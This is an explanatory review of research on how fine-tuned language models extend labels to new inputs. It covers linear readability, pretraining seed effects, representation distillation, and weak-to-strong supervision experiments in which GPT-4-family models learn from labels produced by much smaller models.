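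The probe uses the activations at the end of the subject's name, reduced to the 16 directions in which they vary most. The researchers tested it only on subjects they had not used to fit it. For recall and generalization, they compared the model's probabilities for only the relation's possible answers, so the model's answer for Paris counts as correct if it gives "Europe" a higher probability than any other continent.

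All three measures calculate accuracy separately for each correct answer and then average the results, so a common answer counts no more than a rare one. If 60 of 100 places were in Europe, a model that always answered "Europe" would be right 60% of the time but would score 20%, the average of 100% for Europe and 0% for each of the four other continents. The readability measure also subtracts the score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

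The probe and the fine-tuned model learn from the same subjects, sorted into the same groups, because renaming Europe "crab" doesn't change which places belong together. Readability therefore measures how well a linear classifier on the frozen model does at almost the same task, which makes a correlation with generalization less surprising. But fine-tuning could change every parameter, so the fine-tuned model wasn't limited to what a linear classifier could do.

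### Readability against recall

The team tested 11 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations. Most came from existing collections, and six new ones covered facts about towns, such as their region or elevation. The team left out two relations about spelling because a model could get the answer from the letters of the subject.

The table gives the range of correlations with generalization over the 11 models. Each correlation compares the 70 relations within one model.

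| Predictor | Alone | Controlling for the other predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87–0.92 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63–0.74 | 0.40–0.58 |

Controlling for recall means removing whatever recall predicts from both readability and generalization, then correlating what is left. If L, R and G stand for readability, recall and generalization, the formula is

partial correlation of L and G = (*r*_LG − *r*_LR × *r*_RG) / √((1 − *r*_LR²)(1 − *r*_RG²))

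If *r*_LG is 0.90 and *r*_RG is 0.70, which are typical values, and the correlation between readability and recall is 0.57, then the partial correlation with generalization is about 0.85 for readability and 0.52 for recall. The correlation falls more for recall because readability also predicts much of what recall predicts about generalization.

Mehri and Schütze also controlled for the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. With all four controls, readability still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 with generalization. Squaring these figures shows that readability accounts for about half to two-thirds of the variation that the controls leave unexplained. The frequency control is approximate because the counts came from one public body of text, which stood in for the pretraining data of all 11 models.

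### Other labels and wrong answers

A random label might happen to suit its answer, so the team repeated the experiment with new labels. They fine-tuned their smallest model on every relation three times, each time with a new random assignment of animals and a new training seed. The correlations were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. Labels from 13 other categories, such as artefacts, gave 0.91 to 0.93. In ten models, repeated runs on 17 of the relations gave 0.78 to 0.95. The choice of labels made little difference. But all the runs used the same split between training and test subjects, so they don't show how much the results depend on which subjects the model sees in training.

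The researchers also analysed 37,571 wrong answers. Each wrong animal corresponds to a wrong original answer, so a model that says "zebra" for Munich has in effect put Munich in Asia. For each error, they checked whether the implied answer, here Asia, was among the probe's top three or the pretrained model's top three. When several explanations matched an error, the researchers split the credit equally among them. To estimate how many matches were coincidence, they shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors and counted again.

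| Explanation | Share of errors | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Among the probe's top three answers | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| Among the pretrained model's top three answers | 11.5% | 7.3% |

The probe accounts for only about a fifth of the errors, which is 12.7 points more than coincidence and 4.2 more than the pretrained model's own ranking. This comparison improves on the correlations because it concerns single subjects within a relation, so differences between relations don't affect it. But the probe and the fine-tuned model learned from the same subjects, which could lead them to similar mistakes.

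### Why recall is the weaker predictor

To extend "crab" from Paris to Munich, fine-tuning has to find something that the activations for European places share. A good linear probe shows that such a shared feature exists, but correct recall doesn't, because a model can recall each fact by a route that works for that fact alone.

An earlier study, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), found that a model can recall facts even when a linear map reproduces its answers poorly. The researchers tried to replace the model's computation for each relation with a single linear map from the subject's activations to the activations that determine the answer. For almost half of 47 relations, the map gave the model's own answer more than 60% of the time. It did much worse for others, such as a company's chief executive, although the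 researchers tested it only on facts that the model had right.

Recall's weakness may also come partly from how Mehri and Schütze measured it. Four of the town relations sort towns into five bands by latitude, longitude, elevation or population, with answers such as "lowest population (150 to 39,653)". A model could represent population well but not the limits of these bands, and its recall score would then understate how much information it has about population.

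Asking the model whether answers are right is therefore a weak test for the supervisor with 100 labelled answers. The model may judge answers correctly when she asks and still not extend her labels by correctness after fine-tuning. A probe for correctness, tested on answers she can judge, would probably be more informative. Even a good probe result would not be enough, because her task is harder than the one with animals. In that task, no shortcut such as a confident tone competed with the continents, the labels were mostly accurate, and the test places came from the same pool as the training places.

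### How often pretraining text pairs subject and answer

Relations may differ in readability because pretraining text mentions some subjects together with their answers much more often than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues. They used each map to edit the activations for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They measured how linear a relation was by the share of edits that worked. They also counted how often subject and answer appeared in the same stretch of training text, searching about 2 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) for two sizes of OLMo, an open model with public training data.

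The number of joint appearances had a correlation of 0.82 with linearity, against 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the answer's. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once subjects and answers had appeared together often enough:

| Model | Parameters | Average joint appearances needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
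| OLMo | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

In OLMo, it didn't matter whether a relation reached this number early or late in pretraining. Some relations that appeared less often also became linear, so reaching it isn't necessary. The larger models needed fewer appearances, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

The relation between stars and their constellations is a good candidate for inert facts. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the pretraining data. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo named the right constellation 84% of the time after five examples in the prompt, but only 44% of the edits worked. That gap was unusually large. In the finished model, accuracy and linearity differed by 11 points on average, which may be why recall still predicts generalization fairly well. Merullo and colleagues did not fine-tune the model on new labels, so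 they don't show whether it could build on the constellation facts.

Their result also points to a missing control in the animal experiments. Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often a subject appears, but not for how often it appears with its answer. Joint appearances were more closely related to linearity than subject frequency was, so they could have raised both readability and generalization.

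A more recent test, in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker correlation. Across 28 relations in a newer 7-billion-parameter OLMo, joint appearances had a correlation of 0.46 with how often the linear map matched the model's answer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer test used a rank correlation, counted joint appearances within whole documents, and measured matches with the model's answer instead of how often edits worked.

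Another predictor did better in the same model. Rohweder and colleagues put each subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for" and estimated from its activations which words the model was ready to produce. The higher the answer to a relation ranked among these words, the better a linear map worked for that relation, with a correlation of 0.74 in this model and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six others. They conclude that linearity depends on the answer's salience, meaning how readily the activations for a subject lead to that answer before the prompt mentions the relation. This sense of salience is narrower than the salience of a feature in training or prompting.

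These measures are also easy to get wrong. Two relations, about presidents' birth years and election years, at first had perfect scores because both the model and the linear map produced only a blank space. With this error left in, the correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) reports that linearity also varies between models and layers, and that rewording a relation can change it.

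### Testing for cause

Mehri and Schütze's main result is a correlation across relations, which differ in many ways besides readability. European places, for example, tend to share languages, currencies and spelling patterns as well as a continent. If a relation's answer goes along with many other properties, that might make the relation both easy to read and easy to extend, even if readability has no effect on extension.

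As with extractability, showing that readability affects whether a model extends the labels would require changing readability before fine-tuning while keeping the subjects, the labels and the model's recall the same. One could, for example, remove the directions that the probe relies on, check that the model still recalls the facts, and see whether it can still extend the labels. One could also pretrain copies of a model on texts that differ in how often they pair subjects with answers. Merullo and colleagues say they can't make causal claims because pretraining such copies costs too much.

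In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained small models on invented biographies of 100,000 fictional people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of those people. When each person had a single biography with the facts in a fixed order, the models memorised the text but answered questions about the other half badly, whatever their size. Accuracy rose sharply when the biographies varied in wording and order. Probes could then extract a person's details almost linearly from the activations for the name, which they could not do for the models trained on single biographies.

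Because the researchers controlled the text, this shows that varied text causes both better readability and better answers, but not that one leads to the other. The questions also asked for the facts themselves, whereas Mehri and Schütze tested new labels built on known facts. Yang and Park ran a more direct test by changing the representation and leaving the text alone. They copied one model's activations into another and found that the second model generalized better after fine-tuning.

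## The same pretraining with different random seeds

Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models that differ only in their random seeds, whereas the relations whose linear readability Mehri and Schütze compared differ in more than one way. Yang and Park could also change what a model had learned in pretraining and test whether it then generalized better on a new task.

### A map the models never see

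*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) introduced the original set-up, which uses the positions of 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones. Yang and Park's version also has 5,175 cities. Each city appears in the text only as a code. For example, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728" gives the distance between two cities. The statements cover seven geometric tasks, which in Park's version were distance, triangle area, perimeter, angle, compass direction, whether a point lies inside a shape, and whether two lines cross. Yang and Park's list also includes distance and angle but may differ slightly. Half of Yang and Park's text introduces temporary points with explicit coordinates, but the cities' coordinates never appear, so a model has to work out where the cities are from the statements about them.

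After pretraining, Yang and Park fine-tuned each model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Random guessing is correct about 6% of the time, and always giving the most common angle, 10%.

In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, but the test mixed the two groups. Suppose a model's map of the Americas is accurate but turned by 40 degrees relative to its map of everywhere else. Two lines in the Americas that point at 30 and 75 degrees then appear at 70 and 115, so the angle between them is still 45. If the second line is in Europe, it stays at 75 degrees, and the model answers 5 instead of 45. A model with two misaligned maps can therefore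 fit all the fine-tuning labels and fail the test, just as a model that goes by confidence fits all the supervisor's 100 labels.

### Similar losses, different results

The models' final pretraining losses (average prediction errors) were within 5% of each other, but their best cross-group scores ranged from 7% to 50%. The table shows how these scores were distributed.

| Cross-group accuracy | Models |
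|---|---|
| 40% or more | 3 |
| 30–40% | 12 |
| 20.5–30% | 47 |
| 20.5% or less | 216 |

Yang and Park count only scores above 20.5% as generalization, because models that had never seen the two groups together reached up to 20%. By this standard, more than three-quarters of the models failed to generalize.

Models with a lower pretraining loss tended to generalize better, but the correlation was only −0.41, so loss accounts for about 17% of the variation. The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of the 15 best generalizers, compared with an average of 1.5 for 27 models picked at random. Matching the losses more closely made little difference. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45% among 266 models that were each fine-tuned from the point in pretraining where they first reached the same loss. Accuracy on the pretraining tasks didn't distinguish good generalizers from bad ones at any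 stage, and neither did accuracy on the fine-tuning task. The median model got 89% of new within-group angles right, and models that failed to generalize across groups did as well on these as models that succeeded.

The order of the fine-tuning examples mattered less than the pretraining seed. In a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned ten times, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variation. A smaller test gave 90%, but the researchers had picked its seven models to cover the whole range. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found large differences from fine-tuning alone. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on pairs that swapped subject and object it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The two results are compatible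 if BERT resembled Yang and Park's models with middling scores, which did depend on the fine-tuning seed. One of these models scored between 9% and 31%.

To see whether a seed's starting weights or its order of training examples (data order) mattered, Yang and Park paired each of ten models' starting weights with the data order of each of the other nine, and pretrained all 90 combinations. A model's original score did not predict how well its starting weights worked with other data orders, or how well its data order worked with other starting weights. Good results seem to come from particular combinations, though Yang and Park trained each one only once.

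### Supplying the true coordinates

If failing models lack a consistent map, giving them one should improve their accuracy. Yang and Park converted each city's true coordinates into a list of 128 numbers and added the list to the model's activations wherever the city appeared, in every layer after the first. Average cross-group accuracy rose from 17% to 90%.

Adding a fixed list of numbers for each city could also help by making the city easier to recognise, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the coordinates shuffled among the cities. These models still got 87% of within-group angles right but only 17% of cross-group ones, so the improvement came from the correct geometry.

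This experiment used a separate implementation with eight pretraining tasks, so its figures aren't comparable with those of the 278 models. Its models also received the coordinates throughout pretraining and relied on them at test time. The experiment shows that an accurate map is enough for good generalization, but not that fine-tuning would find such a map in an ordinary model.

### Copying activations or outputs

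The next experiment moved a map that one model had learned into another. Yang and Park call the method representation distillation. A model that generalizes well serves as the teacher, and a model that generalizes badly as the recipient. The recipient first continues its pretraining with an added penalty for differing from the teacher:

penalty = 2 × ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*_teacher(*x*)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's activations on text *x* after the fifth of its six layers. The penalty still applies during the fine-tuning that follows.

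For comparison, the researchers trained the same recipients to copy the teacher's probabilities for the next character. This cut the difference between the two models' probabilities by more than half but didn't improve generalization, even with five times the weight on copying. The table gives cross-group accuracy.

| Method | Poor model A | Poor model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 7.5% |
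| Copying the teacher's outputs | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Copying the teacher's activations | 28.0% | 27.1% |

Two models can thus give almost the same outputs on pretraining text and still differ in what they can learn next. But the gain fell far short of the 90% that true coordinates gave, and it depended on keeping the teacher's influence during fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the penalty after the first stage, model A reached 20% and then fell back to 13%, while model B reached 10%. When they kept a penalty but used the recipient's own activations after copying as its target, the two models reached 12–17%.

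The method also requires a teacher that already extends the task correctly. Yang and Park identified theirs by its score on the cross-group test, but no one could score that test on inputs that people cannot judge.

### Two groups that never met

Yang and Park also pretrained models on text in which no statement related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. Such text contains little information about how the maps of the two regions fit together. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs from these models scored above 20% across groups.

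Supplying the missing statements later didn't repair this. The researchers trained such models further on all seven pretraining tasks, with cities from both groups, and then fine-tuned them on angles. Accuracy averaged 11%, and none of the 25 runs passed 20.5%. Copying activations from a teacher whose pretraining had mixed the groups raised one model's accuracy from 8% to 32%, although its fine-tuning examples still kept the groups apart.

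Park had found a related limit when adding 100 invented cities to a model pretrained on all seven tasks. After fine-tuning on angles involving the new cities, the model could use them in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances. Some kinds of training data therefore seem to connect new information to a model's existing map much better than others.

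### Penalising change during fine-tuning

Models without a suitable map still learned the within-group angles. Yang and Park suspected that fine-tuning had reshaped their activations to fit the labels. Models whose parameters changed more during fine-tuning did tend to generalize worse (correlation −0.40).

In a further test, all 278 models were fine-tuned again with a penalty on changes to their fifth-layer activations. The penalty compared each model's activations with its own recent ones, updated at intervals, so it slowed change without preventing it. Within-group accuracy now ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with cross-group accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Models that could learn the task without much change to their activations were more likely to extend it correctly.

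This suggests fine-tuning under the penalty and checking whether the model can still fit the labels it has, which requires no labels for the inputs people can't judge. But this check could mislead the supervisor with 100 answers. The city models had no ready-made shortcut, whereas pretraining may already have made confidence easy for her model to use. The model could then fit her labels by confidence without much change.

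The penalty did little to repair poor models. One stayed at 6–9% under every version tried. Holding activations too close to their pretrained state also harmed good models, two of which ended below their original level.

Models that scored higher under the penalty also tended to make better teachers. When Yang and Park copied the activations of 274 models, one at a time, into the same poorly performing recipient, the recipient's results correlated at 0.70 with the teachers' penalised scores. In a smaller comparison with 29 teachers, the gains correlated at −0.21 with the teachers' scores from ordinary fine-tuning. Copying activations therefore does not transfer quite the same quality that originally separated the 278 models.

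The researchers looked for a property of the pretrained model that would predict how well it generalized. Summaries of the map, including how well a linear probe recovered the cities' coordinates, had correlations of at most 0.16 with generalization. The score of a probe trained to read the answer to the new task from the frozen model had a correlation of 0.32 with the results of ordinary fine-tuning and 0.64 with those of penalised fine-tuning. The 27 models with the best probe scores included seven of the 15 best generalizers, but the sample is too small to show that choosing models by probe score works better than choosing them by pretraining loss.

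### How starting weights decide what fine-tuning reuses

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how pretraining can hide such a difference. They study a very simple network in which each input feature has a hidden weight and an output weight, and the feature's influence is essentially their product. An influence of 6 could be 2 × 3 or 0.1 × 60 without changing the network's outputs. But fine-tuning in their set-up keeps the hidden weights and resets the output weights, so how the influence was split between the two affects what the network learns next.

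The split depends on the relative size of the two layers' starting weights. Anguita and colleagues measure this by λ, which is 0 when the layers start equal and approaches −1 as the hidden weights become much smaller than the output weights. They prove that fine-tuning picks, among all the rules that fit the new data exactly, the one whose features have the lowest total cost. Using a feature with strength *z* costs

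cost = (*K*/4) × (1 − √(1 + 4*z*²/*K*²) + (2*z*/*K*) × arcsinh(2*z*/*K*))

If the output weights restart at zero, then

*K* = 2*c*(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/*c*)²))

where β is the feature's influence after pretraining and *c* the overall scale of the starting weights. A feature that pretraining used has a larger *K*, which makes it cheaper. The table gives the cost of using one feature with strength 1, for *c* = 0.001 and β = 3.16 for a pretrained feature (0 for a new one).

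| | Equal layers (λ = 0) | Much smaller hidden weights (λ = −0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained feature | 0.078 | 1.59 |
| New feature | 2.96 | 5.26 |
| New feature costs more by | 38 times | 3.3 times |
| Saving if two pretrained features share the work | 50% | 21% |

With equal layers, the network strongly favours features from pretraining but tends to use many of them. With small hidden weights, it favours pretrained features less but tends more to use only the few that matter, which Anguita and colleagues describe as refining features as well as reusing them. They prove that no choice of starting weights gives both preferences at full strength. In their simulations, equal layers do better when the new task needs all the pretrained features, and smaller hidden weights do better when it needs only a few.

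The researchers also tested larger networks. A ResNet-18 pretrained on 98 classes of small photographs learned to separate two further classes better when its early layers had started with smaller weights. Small Transformers trained on modular arithmetic showed a similar trend. The ResNet results didn't improve with every reduction in the starting weights, and the researchers didn't control how many pretrained features the new task needed.

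The theory proves, in a simple case, that two networks can learn the same function in pretraining and then generalize differently from new data. It doesn't explain why Yang and Park's models differ, because all 278 started with weights of the same scale.

### Ten copies of a language model

Yang and Park repeated part of their work on Pythia, a family of open language models, at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues had retrained five sizes of Pythia with different seeds, bringing each size to ten versions (*PolyPythias*, 2025). Accuracy on standard tests was largely stable across seeds, and probes recovered linguistic information about equally well. But the versions agreed only moderately on individual answers (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

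The new task used 400 invented people in 60 invented cities and 20 invented countries. The fine-tuning text gave each person's city and each city's country. It also included questions about which country a person lives in, but only for 240 of the people. The test asked the same question about the other 160. A model could memorise the 240 answers or learn to combine the two facts, but only combining them helps on the test, where chance accuracy is 5%.

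After ordinary fine-tuning, the ten versions ranged from 21% to 32% at the smaller size and from 30% to 54% at the larger one. The researchers then copied activations from strong versions into weak ones and, as a control, pulled each weak version towards its own activations. The table shows results for layer 10 of 12 in the smaller model and layer 22 of 24 in the larger one, at the middle of three penalty strengths.

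| Weak version | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pulled towards its own activations | Pulled towards a strong version's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 22.2% | 25.6% | 40.3% |
| 410 million, first | 27.8% | 41.7% | 49.4% and 56.2% |
| 410 million, second | 37.0% | 36.1% | 49.7% and 54.2% |

The two figures in the last column are for different teachers. At the larger size, copying clearly beat the control in 22 of the 24 settings that used layers 20 and 22. Copying at layer 16 added little, and an earlier attempt with shallower layers and stronger penalties had failed. Copying outputs again had little effect, although it brought agreement on the next token to 92–96%.

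The language models support the claim that activations contain information that outputs don't, but they are weaker evidence that results depend heavily on the pretraining seed. The spread between seeds was much smaller than the sevenfold range in the city models. One of the two larger teachers scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, no better than the weakest version. The ten 410-million-parameter runs also included the two that van der Wal and colleagues identified as outliers because their training loss jumped suddenly. Part of the spread at that size may therefore come from pretraining runs that went wrong.

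Yang and Park acknowledge that nobody knows whether the effect holds in much larger pretraining runs, and that they haven't found which property of the activations matters. Their main causal results come from six-layer models with a vocabulary of 73 characters. Both work at a company, Prior Computers, and their paper is a preprint. Park's earlier study and the theory by Anguita and colleagues appeared at ICML, a peer-reviewed conference.

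## GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model

Yang and Park's city models failed across groups even though every label they saw in fine-tuning was correct. A model trained on labels from a weaker model may also learn its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues used a small language model to supervise a much larger one. The larger model usually became more accurate than its supervisor, which they suggested was because the task was already salient to it.

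### Three training runs and one ratio

The small model stands in for a person who supervises a more capable system. The team used base models (pretrained but not yet fine-tuned) from the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data. The computation spent on pretraining them spanned a ten-million-fold range. "GPT-2-level" refers to a small member of this family, not to GPT-2 itself. Each experiment had three steps:

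1. Fine-tune a small model on half of the data with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on the other half are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on this task.

The performance gap recovered compares the three accuracies:

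gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio is 0 if the student copies its supervisor perfectly and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. It doesn't measure the size of the gain. With the same supervisor and a ceiling of 62%, a student at 61.5% would score 0.75 for an improvement of 1.5 points. Calculating the ratio also requires correct labels, which nobody would have for a task too hard for humans to judge.

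### Results on three kinds of task

The language tasks came from 22 existing datasets, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. In the chess task, the model had to find the best move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, which developers use to train chatbots, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred.

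| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | As the student gets larger | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | rises | an added confidence term |
| Chess | near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% for small gaps in size | falls | supervising in several small steps |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | little change | further unsupervised training on similar conversations |

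The remedy used for chess has a small model label puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a still larger one. The same method gave only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but a gap remained, especially in reward modelling. The researchers concluded from this that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

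### Salience as the explanation

The student is trained to predict the supervisor's labels, so it isn't obvious why it should do better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues conjecture that the student already represents the task. For example, a model that can write complicated code should have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, and the weak labels only have to elicit that knowledge.

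EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, restates this in terms of prior probability. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior for the truth.

If this is right, a strong model should need very little supervision to start doing the task. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the language tasks by putting five labelled examples in a prompt, with no fine-tuning. With correct labels, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning. With weak labels they did worse, though better when the supervisor was stronger, and they still matched or beat the same models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on a whole set of weak labels. Smaller models did poorly. These results fit the idea that the examples mostly identify a task the large models already know, as Si and colleagues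 suggested for GPT-3.

The differences between the three kinds of task are harder to explain. Reward modelling fits the hypothesis, since Burns and colleagues suggest that comparing two replies may not be a natural or salient task for a base model. Further training on similar conversations, without the human ratings, increased the share of the performance gap recovered by 10 to 20 points.

The chess results fit this explanation less well. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, and larger models solved more puzzles before any fine-tuning. The task should have been more salient in larger students, but they recovered a smaller part of the gap. Some students with very weak supervisors even did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so training on the weak labels had reduced an ability they already had. Larger students also agreed with their supervisors less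 often, as on the other tasks, so closer copying doesn't explain why they recovered less of the gap.

The training also differed between tasks. The weak labels were probabilities in the language and reward tasks but single moves in chess. Students made two passes through the data for language, five for chess and one for reward modelling, and only the language runs stopped early when accuracy on held-out weak labels stopped improving. Salience may account for part of the difference in results between tasks, but this comparison can't isolate its effect.

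### How much the student copies

Burns and colleagues measured copying by how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the student gets 75 right. If their errors were independent, the student would repeat about 10 of the supervisor's 40 errors, and the two would agree on about 55 questions. If they agree on 75, the student has repeated 20 of the 40. On any yes-or-no task, a student whose agreement with its supervisor equals its accuracy has repeated exactly half of the supervisor's errors.

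Agreement was consistently above the supervisor's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. In the example, agreement above 60 would mean more than 12 repeated errors, which is not far above the 10 expected by chance. Both models might also miss some questions because they are hard. *CritICL* (2026) found that small and large models of the same family tend to fail in the same ways. The rank correlation between how often each type of failure occurred in the small models and in the large one was 0.91 for Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.88 for Meta's Llama models. These correlations compare types of failure, not answers to the same questions, but they are a reason not to treat all agreement as imitation.

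The course of training gives clearer evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Without weak labels to copy, it would have no reason to get worse on new questions so early. Stopping when true accuracy was highest would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. This isn't possible in practice because it requires correct labels. A real supervisor could use accuracy on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop, but that captured only about a third of the gain on language tasks.

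Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit the errors. Burns and colleagues infer that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to learn, at least from limited data.

### When the supervisor's errors are easy to learn

What a student learns should therefore depend on how easy the errors are to predict. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on a mid-sized GPT-4-family model's frozen activations for about 23,000 science questions. The supervisors were probes that could use only some of the activations. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it did little better than its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as a supervisor's, the student was much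 more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to one supervisor's labels, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, and came close to that supervisor's original accuracy.

Marty and colleagues' compression theory predicts this pattern. If labels are right 70% of the time, the rule "accept if correct" leaves about 0.88 bits per label unexplained, or about 11,500 bits over the 13,000 questions the supervisors labelled. Copying the supervisor gives a shorter description of the labels if the student can describe the supervisor's errors in fewer bits than that. Random errors have no shorter description than a list of them, which takes the same 0.88 bits per label, so copying them saves nothing. A rule such as "wrong on the longest questions" takes very few bits to describe. When the researchers fine-tuned students on labels with errors of that kind,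 the students learned those errors much faster than the errors of a weak model.

In an extreme version, the team added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's label, so the model could copy the label just by reading it. The average gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

This result matters because future models will probably be much better at predicting people than these students were at predicting small models. Pretraining on human text teaches a model what people tend to say, including their mistakes, so "what the supervisor would say" may be a salient feature. Burns and colleagues name this as one of two main reasons their experiment may make the real problem look easier than it is. Predicting a person's judgement will usually be harder than reading a verdict in the prompt, so the test with added verdicts is a worst case. It is unclear how close training with a human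 supervisor would come to it.

### Training a student to trust itself

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the training objective. It has the same effect as replacing each weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. If the supervisor gives a claim a 0.3 chance of being true and the student gives it 0.8, ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target is instead 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer.

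Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rose from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. When α is at least 0.5, the target can't favor a different answer from the student's own, whatever the supervisor's label. The weak labels thus have most of their influence early, when they steer the student towards a task, and later training mainly reinforces the student's own answers.

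For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors. In a few settings, the student agreed with its supervisor less often than it was correct, which means it repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

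The term contains no information about which view is right, so it should help only where the student's confident view is the intended one. The exceptions are consistent with this. The term made small students slightly worse, and it helped little or did harm on datasets where larger models performed worse even with correct labels. It also barely helped when each question included the supervisor's verdict, where the average gap recovered was 0.046, against about 0.8 on the original tasks. In the case of the supervisor with 100 labelled answers, if a model had started to judge answers by their confident tone, the term would make it rely on tone more.

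The researchers also knew that the two classes were balanced, so they adjusted the rounding threshold to count exactly half of each batch as positive. This made little difference in most settings but a significant one in a few. A supervisor who doesn't know what share of the hard answers is correct can't set the threshold this way.

### Tasks the student had already seen

The other main caveat is that the student may have seen people do the tasks during pretraining. Web text contains many science questions with answers, for example. A superhuman model's best judgements might instead come from reinforcement learning or from patterns no person has described. Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to draw out, so their results may be too optimistic. They suspect that having the tasks in the pretraining data inflates the results of prompting even more than those of fine-tuning.

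They tried to rule out such exposure with DINO image models, which had learned from pictures without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older network, and the students were linear probes on the frozen DINO models.

| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO, vision transformer | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

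Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so a model can outperform its supervisor without having seen the task's labels in pretraining. But the kinds of object in a photograph are visible in it, while whether a long program is safe may be less obvious from the text a model has read.

A later study of chess suggests that performance can depend heavily on pretraining data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models played worse as positions became less like those in the relevant training data. At the lowest reasoning setting, even the most recent models tested proposed illegal moves in more than half of the least familiar positions, compared with at most 2.2% of the familiar ones. The study measured what models can do rather than what weak labels can draw out of them, but its results are relevant here because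 supervision can't draw out an ability that a model lacks.

### Repeating the experiment with open models

The GPT-4 models of 2023 are long superseded, and outsiders could not repeat the experiment on them. EleutherAI repeated it with open models from two different families, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used the original 22 language datasets and three more. On four of the 25, all the models were almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. On each of the other 21, the student beat its supervisor. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared architecture or shared pretraining data.

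The attempts to increase it mostly failed. The confidence term beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.135 and 0.079 on two tests). This is consistent with the original result, which also showed little benefit for models of about this size. EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement. They point out that after many rounds the student would probably settle on whatever function is most salient to it, whether or not that function is related to the task.

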